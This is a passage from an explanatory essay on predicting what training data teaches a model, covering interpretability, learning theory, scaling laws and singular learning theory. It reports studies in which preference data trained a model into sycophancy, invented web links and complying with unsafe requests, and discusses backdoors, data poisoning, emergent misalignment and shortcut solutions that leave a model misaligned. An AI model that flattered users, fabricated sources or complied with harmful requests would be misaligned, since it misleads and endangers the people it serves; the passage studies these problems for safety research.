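That discovery depended on someone knowing which behaviour to examine. The ambitious camp seems right that partial tools offer little assurance about behaviours nobody has thought of, but it has no complete explanation of any model that people use.

### Examining the data before training

Bhalla and colleagues used an SAE, though it is only a partial tool, to predict what a dataset would teach a model. The dataset, Dolci, is open and includes pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The model was a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 that they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers. For each pair, they measured which SAE features were more active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They then grouped related features and looked for groups that the preferences consistently favoured in some part of the dataset.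 They predicted that training on the pairs would make the features in those groups more active in the model's own answers.

The researchers then trained the model and compared the predicted changes with the observed ones. Across the whole dataset, the two agreed closely, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data, R² was 0.58. The method showed that some pairs rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and after training the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard tests. Other pairs encouraged sycophantic answers to physics questions, or web links in answers on sensitive topics, and those links were almost always invented.

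The close agreement is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Its prompts came from Dolci, so the result is little evidence of how the model would change on out-of-distribution inputs.

The team also tried to stop the model from learning traits they did not want. In theory, preference training multiplies the model's original probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each trait, then cancelling a term removes the incentive to learn that trait. The most direct way is to subtract a score for the trait, s, from the reward, r:

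new reward = r − λs

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Three other methods aim at the same result by different routes.

| Method | Change during training | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Subtract a trait score from the reward | Among the best for formatting; most consistent for restoring refusals of harmful requests |
| Data filtering | Remove examples or tokens that show the trait | Among the best for formatting when applied to tokens; weaker on diffuse planted traits |
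| Activation steering | Push the activations towards the trait, so that the weights need not change to produce it | Worked on planted traits; on refusals, steering the preferred answers made the steering direction less effective |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction that asks for the trait, and drop it after training | Worked on planted traits; no consistent gain on refusals |

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers planted the traits by altering the data for 5% of prompts. One was a habit of mentioning goblins, like the one OpenAI had found in its own models, and it spread to half of the model's answers on a set of test questions. The interventions greatly reduced most planted traits, but traits already in Dolci were harder to remove. On average, the best intervention reduced each of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, but only the drop in invented links was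 statistically significant. Even after the researchers filtered out pairs that encouraged questionable fan fiction, training strengthened that habit somewhat. The data from the earlier stage of fine-tuning contained a larger set of similar examples.

Bhalla and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the assumption that traits are independent and simply add together. Flattery about physics, for example, is related to flattery in general and to politeness. Correcting one kind of formatting usually changed the others, though corrections based on SAE features had less effect on them.

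In a less direct approach, Anthropic researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in uninterrupted conversations, although the researchers had not directly trained it to do so. After this training, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those conversations, and deleting the implanted patterns undid most of the improvement.

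### What a perfect description would leave out

Suppose researchers had a perfect description of one trained network, covering every unit and every input. They could explain each of its answers, including its answer to a hidden trigger, so its inference-opacity would be gone. They still would not know what the same training procedure would have produced from different data. To predict that, they would need to know how data, starting values and settings lead to weights, including for datasets nobody has tried, and the description covers only one set of weights. They also could not use it to identify the data the network had learned from, since different training histories can end in the same weights.

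Modular addition shows the gap clearly because the description of the trained network is nearly complete. Zhong and colleagues kept the training set fixed and varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. The learned method switched sharply between clock and pizza, and many networks ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel. A full account of one network could therefore be wrong about a similar network trained on the same data. The five frequencies also don't explain two findings by Nanda and colleagues: their networks grokked only with weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) or a similar constraint, and the delay before generalization disappeared with enough training data.

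Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to study training. Knowing which frequencies the finished network relies on, they measured how well earlier versions of it would perform with those frequencies alone. They found that the clock mechanism formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. The rise came while the network was losing what it had memorised. But the measurement requires the finished network, and the researchers had no general way to predict when the rise would come.

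Regularities that hold across many networks would be more helpful. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are versions of one more abstract method. It also describes an earlier claim of this kind that failed. Researchers had proposed a universal algorithm for networks that combine permutations, but others who trained such networks under identical conditions found different circuits. Describing a single network is not enough to establish a regularity, which takes many training runs or a theory of the training process.

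The forecasts by Bhalla and colleagues start from the data, which makes them the closest interpretability has come to reducing training-opacity. They are possible because the model already has the relevant features, and the last stage of training mainly strengthens or weakens some of them. Bhalla and colleagues think this stage can hardly teach a trait the model almost never shows beforehand. Pretraining begins with random weights, so there are no learned features to base such a forecast on.

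## What learning theory explains, and what it can predict

Statistical learning theory, which is older than deep learning, connects training data to a single number, the error rate on new examples. Its simplest form guarantees nothing useful about a large network.

### A guarantee too weak to use

Suppose a training method can return any model from a fixed list H of |H| models. If we pick one of them and then test it on n examples drawn independently from the training distribution, its error rate on this sample will probably be close to its true error rate, which is the share of mistakes it would make over the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate exceeds the sample error rate by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²).

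But training chooses the model after seeing the examples, and on a long list some models will look good by luck. To cover them all, one adds up the probabilities. The chance that the sample flatters any model by more than ε is then at most |H| × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the classical bound, which holds for every model on the list with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

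true error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible parameter settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. If δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) adds only 3. With 50,000 training examples, dividing the sum by 2n, or 100,000, and taking the square root gives a bound of about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples.

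Counting settings is crude. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces philosophers to a more refined theory, which replaces the count with the capacity of the class of models. Capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels, and it need not increase with the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but infinite capacity. A class has a guarantee of this kind only if its capacity is finite, and a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Textbooks therefore used to advise developers to choose a simple class of models, or to accept some training errors in return for simplicity.

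### Networks that memorise noise

This theory might still have applied to large networks if training only ever reached a small, simple subset of the functions they can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones and trained several standard networks. The table gives their results for networks trained without the usual methods for discouraging memorisation.

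| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.6 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.4 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.2 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

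Random labels contain no pattern, so test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still memorised nearly all the random labels, and took only a little longer than they did to learn the true ones. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

The architecture, its size and the training algorithm cannot by themselves explain good test accuracy, because they were the same in the runs with random labels, where the networks learned nothing useful. This counts against explanations based on capacity, and also against those based on uniform stability, a measure of how much replacing one example can change the result, because that measure ignores the labels. Techniques meant to prevent memorisation do not provide the missing explanation either, since turning on two of them raised Inception's test accuracy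 only from about 86% to 89%.

The result is now ten years old, and its lasting conclusion is that any explanation must involve the data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the randomised share. The networks were learning the remaining pattern and memorising the exceptions, a combination that Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. An attacker who plants a backdoor relies on much the same ability to memorise exceptions while learning the general pattern.

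### Bounds for compressible models

For Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, none of this required a new theory of generalisation. The classical bound treats every model on the list alike. In Wilson (2025), *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the alternative is to give each model h, before seeing the data, a share P(h) of a total of 1. The bound for error rates then becomes:

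true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that equal shares of 1/|H| give the classical bound. When the shares are unequal, a model with a large share gets a strong guarantee however long the list is.

One useful choice gives larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. If a trained network can be compressed to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, so the bound depends on the size of the compressed file and not on the number of parameters. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 from 50,000 examples, the million-parameter network would have to shrink from 4 megabytes to about 180 bytes, not counting the description of its architecture. PAC-Bayes bounds, a related family, save some of these bits by covering a whole distribution of good networks instead of one exact setting of the parameters.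 Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues which guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters has an error rate no higher than 16.6%.

Such bounds also distinguish real labels from random ones. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a useful PAC-Bayes bound for networks trained on images of handwritten digits with their real labels, and a vacuous bound when the labels were random. Both results are correct, because a network can generalize from the real labels but not from random ones.

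The first useful bounds for language models came later, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds worked only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. The later paper counts each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This makes n far larger, and the paper obtains useful bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

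Why should training find compressible networks at all? The usual answer is simplicity bias, a kind of inductive bias, which is the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Wilson illustrates it by fitting points with a curve that may use high powers of x, under a penalty that grows with each power:

penalty = γw₁² + γ²w₂² + γ³w₃² + …, with γ greater than 1

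The method fits a straight line when the points lie on one, although many wigglier curves also pass through them, and it still fits noise despite the penalty. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a penalised curve with powers up to 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised curve of the same order, whatever the amount of data. So a model that can memorise noise can still generalise, and this is not unique to neural networks.

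Nobody writes such a penalty into a network. Gradient descent may provide some of it, since in linear models it finds the solution with the smallest weights. But Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If that holds widely, much of the bias toward simple functions comes from the architecture, and most weight settings that fit the data produce simple functions.

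Sterkenburg and colleagues think this appeal to simplicity is missing a step. The length of a model's description depends on the language used, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good predictions without further assumptions. The classical theorems are about classes of models. Compression bounds do apply to individual models, but they are tight only if the models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen P, which depends on the data.

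The objection is sound, but it doesn't invalidate the bounds. Once a developer has compressed a trained network into a small file, the guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple. The theorem doesn't predict that the next dataset will produce a compressible network. Wilson answers that real data tend to be compressible too. That is probably true, but much of the explanation then depends on a fact about data that nobody has stated precisely. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that datasets may contain simple patterns partly because of how people collect and organise them.

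Even a tight bound, like a low perplexity, describes only an average, so the model could still contain a backdoor. If an attacker wrote some of the training examples, the training set no longer comes from the distribution the developer cares about, so the proof of the bound doesn't apply.

### Networks that can be solved exactly

Actual forecasts come from a different tradition, closer to physics, in which researchers simplify the network until they can solve the equations of training. A deep linear network is what remains after one removes all the nonlinear functions:

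f(x) = W_L × … × W₂ × W₁ × x

Each W is one layer's table of weights. The network is equivalent to a single linear layer, but its depth changes how it learns because the effect of each weight depends on the weights in the other layers.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved these equations. The solution starts from the correlations between the inputs and the correct outputs, which one can divide into independent patterns, each with a strength s. In a dataset about living things, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish. Suppose that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the small starting weights line up with the patterns. Then in a two-layer network the amount a that it has learned of each pattern changes at the rate:

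da/dt = 2a(s − a)

While a is close to zero, it hardly grows. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, and a starts at 0.001 for both, the strong one is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at time 3.45. When the strong pattern is half learned, the network has learned less than 1% of the weak one. Training therefore shows long plateaus and sudden improvements without any sudden change in the data or the algorithm.

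This forecast uses only the dataset and the starting weights, and it closely matches the measured curves in experiments that meet the conditions. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first, but the timing is less exact. According to *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks reproduce some features of how children learn concepts, such as their progress from broad categories to finer ones.

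### Networks that hardly change

A second simplification keeps the nonlinear functions but assumes that the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀. The output is then nearly a linear function of the parameters:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the slopes of the output for input x, one slope per parameter. Multiplying the matching slopes for two inputs and adding up the products gives the neural tangent kernel:

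K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how strongly training on x′ affects the output for x. One small gradient step on x′ changes that output by:

learning rate × error on x′ × K(x, x′)

The three-parameter review classifier illustrates the formula. Its first training review had three positive words and two negative ones, and the new review had one positive word and three negative ones. K is therefore 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 10, where the last 1 comes from the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of 0.5, the first step raised the new review's score z by 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. This positive example raised the score of a mostly negative review largely because both reviews contain negative words.

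K never changes in that classifier, but it normally does in a deep network, because the slopes depend on the parameters. The main result of *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), restated in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), is that as the layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed function throughout any limited period of training. Each weight changes very little, but there are so many weights that the output still changes a great deal. Training a sufficiently wide network then becomes approximately a convex problem, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains.

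Training-opacity almost disappears in this limit. With squared error and small steps, the trained network's output for a new input is a weighted sum of the training answers, plus a contribution from the starting values. Anyone with enough computing power can calculate the weights from K before training starts and see how much each example matters. Researchers can also accurately predict the average test error of such networks on realistic data.

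Real networks usually need fewer examples than the kernel theory predicts. Simon and colleagues attribute the difference to feature learning, in which a network's internal representations adapt to the data. In the kernel limit, those representations barely change from their random initial state, which theorists call lazy training.

The same network can train in either way. Chizat and colleagues showed this with a network of 200 hidden units that had to imitate another network with only three:

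f(x) = (α/200) × sum over the units of aᵢ × max(0, wᵢ · x)

With the multiplier α set to 30, the weights barely moved as the loss fell, but with α at 0.1 they grew and clustered around the directions of the three units the network was trained to reproduce. A small α makes the initial outputs small, so the weights have to change more to fit the data. Simon and colleagues compare this to bending a material, which springs back after a light push but changes its internal structure under a heavy one.

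Whether an infinitely wide network is lazy depends on how its final-layer weights shrink as it widens, though for some years it looked as if such networks could only be lazy. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the limit is lazy, and if they shrink in proportion to 1/width, the network learns features. The feature-learning limit is more realistic but much harder to solve. There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy training. If so, the kernel could help forecast the effects of a fine-tuning dataset, though not those of pretraining.

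### Settings that transfer from small models to large ones

Work on infinite width has had one widely useful result. The best learning rate normally depends on a network's width, so a developer who tunes it on a small model gets the wrong value for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

and similarly for the scale of the starting weights, then asked which exponents c keep training both stable and interesting at infinite width. Only one family of choices lets the network's features evolve. It is called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP.

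When the researchers trained transformers of different widths under the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. Under µP it hardly changed, so a developer can tune η₀ on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. The theory doesn't fully explain this success because it describes infinitely wide networks, while the width of real networks is much smaller than the size of their datasets.

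Theory also explains an odd regularity in how the learning rate, η, shapes training. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. When Cohen and colleagues computed each step from the whole dataset, the largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The growing oscillations push the network towards flatter regions, and later equations that include this effect closely reproduce the path of training. But nobody can yet derive the initial rise in curvature for realistic networks.

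### Forecasting the loss

Developers rely most on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss on new text to its size, its data or the computation spent on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C can stand for any of the three quantities. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest, the reducible loss, falls as C grows. In language models α is usually small. If α is 1/6, using ten times as much computation removes about a third of the reducible loss, and using 64 times as much halves it.

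The forecasts can be very accurate. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies language models whose units communicate in discrete pulses, somewhat as neurons do. The researchers fitted a scaling law to small models trained at four levels of computation, then trained a model with about 2.4 billion parameters using ten times more computation than any of them. The law predicted a loss of 2.74, and the measured loss was 2.76 (perplexities of 15.5 and 15.8).

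But the researchers had to measure the exponent first. Explaining why it has the value it does would be a much harder test of a theory, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest to passing it. Their derivation concerns models that have enough parameters and computation but limited text, and it has three steps:

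1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a dataset of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
2. Each further token of context makes the next token easier to predict, but with diminishing returns. The uncertainty that longer context could still remove shrinks as n^(−γ).
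3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, the remaining loss depends on that reach alone. Substituting the distance from step 1 into step 2 gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141. The measured curves were consistent with both predictions over most of the range tested, and the researchers had not adjusted any number to fit them.

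Counting long word sequences directly is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues had to train language models to estimate γ. Their forecast therefore does not come purely from the text. Different architectures gave similar values, though, which suggests that γ is a property of the data. The tests were also small, on models that could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

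Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, disagree about what sets the exponents. In their view the data hardly affect them. The loss falls as 1/D^(1/3), where D is the number of training tokens, because of the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Two further terms depend on the network's width m and its number of layers ℓ:

L = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

The data would then mainly affect the coefficients, c. Published estimates of the data exponent for Chinchilla, a family of language models, fall on either side of 1/3. The original paper reported 0.28, and a replication found 0.37.

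To halve the part of the loss that depends on data, a developer would need 8 times as much text if the exponent is 1/3, about 40 times as much if it is 0.185, and nearly 140 times as much if it is 0.141. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts could be right, with the statistics of language governing early training and their own mechanism taking over later. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found similar laws in models trained on random walks through networks of points, even though the data contained no power law that could have produced them.

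Theory cannot yet derive the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings, so developers have to measure them. The survey *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists the origin of these exponents and their sensitivity to the data as open problems. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns against treating scaling laws like laws of physics, which are supported by centuries of precise experiments.

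### The case for a mechanics of learning

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single science, which they call learning mechanics. Their five lines of evidence include solvable cases such as deep linear networks, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, and theories that separate the effects of individual settings, as µP does.

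The fifth is that very different systems often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models. If a result doesn't depend on the details of a system, it may have a simple explanation. But the evidence about representations is weaker than it looks, because the apparent similarity depends heavily on how one measures it.

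Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for the finished theory:

- **Fundamental:** it should start from a basic description of training, not from convenient assumptions about the result.
- **Mathematical:** it should make unambiguous quantitative statements.
- **Predictive:** simple, repeatable experiments should be able to check its claims.
- **Comprehensive:** one account should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights.
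- **Intuitive:** it should make deep learning easier to understand.
- **Useful:** it should reduce trial and error, help developers design datasets and give safety work a rigorous basis.
- **Humble:** it should be explicit about where it fails.

No existing result meets all seven criteria. The equations for deep linear networks are fundamental, but nobody uses those networks in practice. Scaling laws are predictive and useful, though their exponents have to be measured.

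Learning mechanics aims to predict average behavior and aggregate quantities such as the loss accurately, but it does not aim to provide a worst-case guarantee. The classical bound does provide one because it holds for every possible data distribution, which is partly why it is so loose. Giving up that guarantee for more accurate predictions is a good trade-off for planning an ordinary training run, but a poor one for defending against data poisoning, because an attacker looks for the atypical dataset on which the usual prediction fails.

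Many researchers doubt that such a theory is possible or worth the effort, partly because capable people have looked for one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers can now test ideas quickly by experiment, that far more of them are working on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. These points make past failure weak evidence against a theory, but they do little to show that a simple one exists. Simon and colleagues also regard work on singular learning theory, a Bayesian approach to the geometry of the loss, as having the same goal.

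Another doubt is whether results from solvable networks apply to large language models. *Position* (2026), a paper about how machine learning research should work, observes that theory often relies on stylised models and limits unlike the most advanced systems, and recommends treating it as partial. Simon and colleagues accept that a full theory of language models will take a long time, but argue that theories of small pieces are already useful. µP supports this, since it works on models that nobody can solve. So far, though, the successes concern quantities that change smoothly with a model's size, and a habit such as flattery may not change that way.

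Some critics think a theory of weights and gradients is at the wrong level, because what matters is how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues expect the field to need a psychology, the study of a model's personality and goals, alongside a physics (their learning mechanics) and a biology (interpretability). This seems right, and it means a developer could not use learning mechanics alone to predict whether a model will deceive its users.

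AI systems might also work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think human experts working with AI are more likely to make the main advances. They also say that theory is already useful, and that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can understand themselves. The last point is the strongest because it would hold even if AI did most of the work.

The objection most relevant to training opacity is that the field needs a theory of data, not of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, but they leave open which properties of a dataset determine what a model learns from it. Cagnetta and colleagues may have found the two properties that determine how quickly the loss falls with more training text. Nobody has a comparable list of properties that predict whether a dataset will teach a model to flatter people or to talk about goblins.

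## What it would take to predict a model from its training data

A developer who asks what a dataset will teach a model could be asking at least five different questions, and current methods answer some much better than others.

| What to predict | Example | How far current methods get |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | The loss on new text after training on ten times as much data | Accurate, given measurements from smaller training runs |
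| Behaviour on familiar inputs | How often the model will flatter users in conversations like those in its fine-tuning data | Good forecasts of average changes after fine-tuning, weaker ones for rare kinds of prompt |
| Behaviour in new situations | What the model will do with a task unlike any in its training or tests | No general method |
| Effect of adding or changing examples | How the answer to one question would differ if 1% of the examples were missing | Nearly exact for small fine-tuning runs that have already finished, poor for pretraining |
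| Worst effect of any change within a limit | The most harm an attacker could do by altering 100 examples | Proofs for narrow properties, such as the label a classifier gives to one picture |

Predicting one target accurately, as a scaling law can for average loss, does not mean the others can be predicted. Predicting behavior in new situations includes predicting emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Predicting the worst effect of any change to the training data requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a stated property of the trained model.

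### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested, as (()) and () are. One rule is to read from left to right and count the brackets still open. The string fails if a closing bracket appears when none is open, or if any bracket is still open at the end. A cruder rule checks only that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones.

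The equal-count rule and the nesting rule both accept two of the 16 possible strings of four brackets, and both reject ten. They disagree about the other four, such as `)()(`, which has two brackets of each kind but is not properly nested. If a training set contains none of those four, both rules fit it perfectly. A test set from the same source will probably lack them too, so a network could score 100% on both sets and we could not tell from those scores which rule it had learned.

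This is underspecification, in which many different models fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. The term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet trained transformers on a bracket task with this gap in the data, and some networks learned to check the nesting while others learned to count. These networks would disagree on a string like `)(`, whereas the clock and pizza networks that add numbers differ inside but mostly give the same answers.

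The bracket case is easy to fix because adding a few of the missing strings rules out counting. But nobody has a list of all the rules that fit a language model's training data, so nobody knows which examples are missing.

### The argument for a science of data and structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI alignment, which means ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a person wants, depends on solving this problem. The paper points out that most current alignment methods, including fine-tuning on good answers and training on human preferences, work by changing the data that the model effectively learns from. Developers therefore shape the model's behaviour indirectly, by choosing data. The data shape the loss, training on that loss builds internal structure, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. The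 paper compares this to industrial chemistry, except that the manufacturer does not know in advance what properties the product will have.

Tests alone cannot fill the gap, because two networks can pass the same tests by different means. Training may also produce the wrong structure, since acting on human values takes many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that complies on most training inputs may be much simpler. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that safety fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, because further training can easily undo it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, makes prediction harder because the model's behaviour determines part of its training data.

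Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two opposing views, one of which is that experiment is enough. On this view, machine learning reached its present capabilities with almost no theory of how structure relates to generalisation, so developers may manage to align future models by trial and error too. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer with the history of the steam engine. Early engineers got by without theory, but as they pushed engines to more extreme pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and safety came to require thermodynamics. The analogy doesn't show that a theory of AI will arrive in time, or that it has to describe internal structure. If anything, though, the problem is harder for AI, because an engineer could raise a boiler's pressure gradually and watch the gauge, whereas nobody knows which difference between testing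 and use will matter for a language model.

The other view is that this understanding is out of reach, and that effort should go into policy and safeguards around deployed models. Researchers who seek this understanding reply that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large models, and that larger models may prove easier to interpret than small ones. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be unattainable. That seems right, since existing tools explain so little of a large model. Safeguards should therefore be built alongside the research rather than in place of it, because they also depend on someone anticipating what the model might do.

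### Why a less accurate solution can win

Underspecification concerns solutions that fit the data equally well. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, describes how learning can favour a simple solution even when a more complicated one fits the data better.

Most of the theory's results are about Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of searching for a single best one. It multiplies each setting's initial probability by e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of examples and the loss is the average over them, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of a solution is the total for all the settings around it, so it is higher when many of those settings work almost as well.

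The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of those neighbours shrinks as the limit on their loss tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. In a model with two weights, if the loss rises as w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss rises as w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2.

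If the loss forms a smooth bowl that rises in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. It is lower when some weights can vary freely or make up for changes in others. Neural networks have many such weights, so their λ can be far below half the total. Researchers estimate λ by starting from a trained network, using random noise to move the weights around nearby, and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

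The trade-off follows from the volume. Most of a solution's probability comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of its own, because e^(−n × loss) becomes small beyond that. Their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ, so the total is about e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the natural logarithm gives each solution a score:

score = n × loss + λ ln n

The solution with the lowest score is the most probable. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.110 and a λ of 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50. If the loss is cross-entropy, the simple solution typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 89.6%, and the complicated one about 90.5%.

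| Examples, n | Score of simple solution | Score of complicated solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 445 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 | Simple |
| 42,600 | 4,793 | 4,793 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 | Complicated |

The simpler, less accurate solution is more probable until there are about 42,600 examples, where 0.010 × n equals 40 × ln n. The odds change abruptly around that point, from roughly 90 to 1 in favour of the simple solution with 500 fewer examples to roughly 90 to 1 against it with 500 more. These figures leave out smaller terms in the theory, which could move the crossing point somewhat.

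If the simple solution is a shortcut and the complicated one is what the developer intended, a model trained on 10,000 correct examples would learn the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this argument to show how a model might become misaligned even though its training data specify aligned behaviour perfectly. More data would eventually fix this, but only because the two solutions have different losses. When the losses are equal, as they are for the two bracket rules, the n × loss terms cancel, and more data of the same kind makes the solution with the lower λ even more probable.

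### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible weights. Nobody has proved that this path leads to the solutions with high Bayesian probability. Wang and Murfet call the link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models but its link to ordinary training is still a conjecture.

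Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that relied on memorised problems. The number of training steps thus played a role similar to n in the table. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses a version of gradient descent with added noise and finds that the weights drift towards regions with more slack. Chiang and colleagues found that randomly drawn networks generalise about as well as trained ones, which also fits the hypothesis because a random draw is more likely to hit a solution with many working neighbours.

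Wang and Murfet tested the connection more directly by using the theory to choose data. They describe the effect of a small change in the data by a linear equation:

change in structure ≈ χ × change in the weights of the examples

Each entry in the table χ is a susceptibility, which measures how much one feature of the network's structure responds when one example counts for slightly more. Solving the equation in reverse gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen change in structure. For the bracket task, the researchers looked for changes that would make one rule less probable by raising its λ relative to the other's. The most useful examples were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers of each bracket. When the researchers adjusted the data accordingly and trained new networks by gradient descent, the share that learned each rule shifted.

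They also studied how an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, forms in a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to tokens the calculation picked out made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

The experiments used small models, but they went from a desired structure to the data that produce it, which is the direction a developer needs. They also required a known target. The researchers could measure how data affected each bracket rule because they already had networks that used it. The theory does not list the solutions that a new dataset makes available, let alone give the loss and λ of each. In *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) still asks which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the data.

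### The influence of one example

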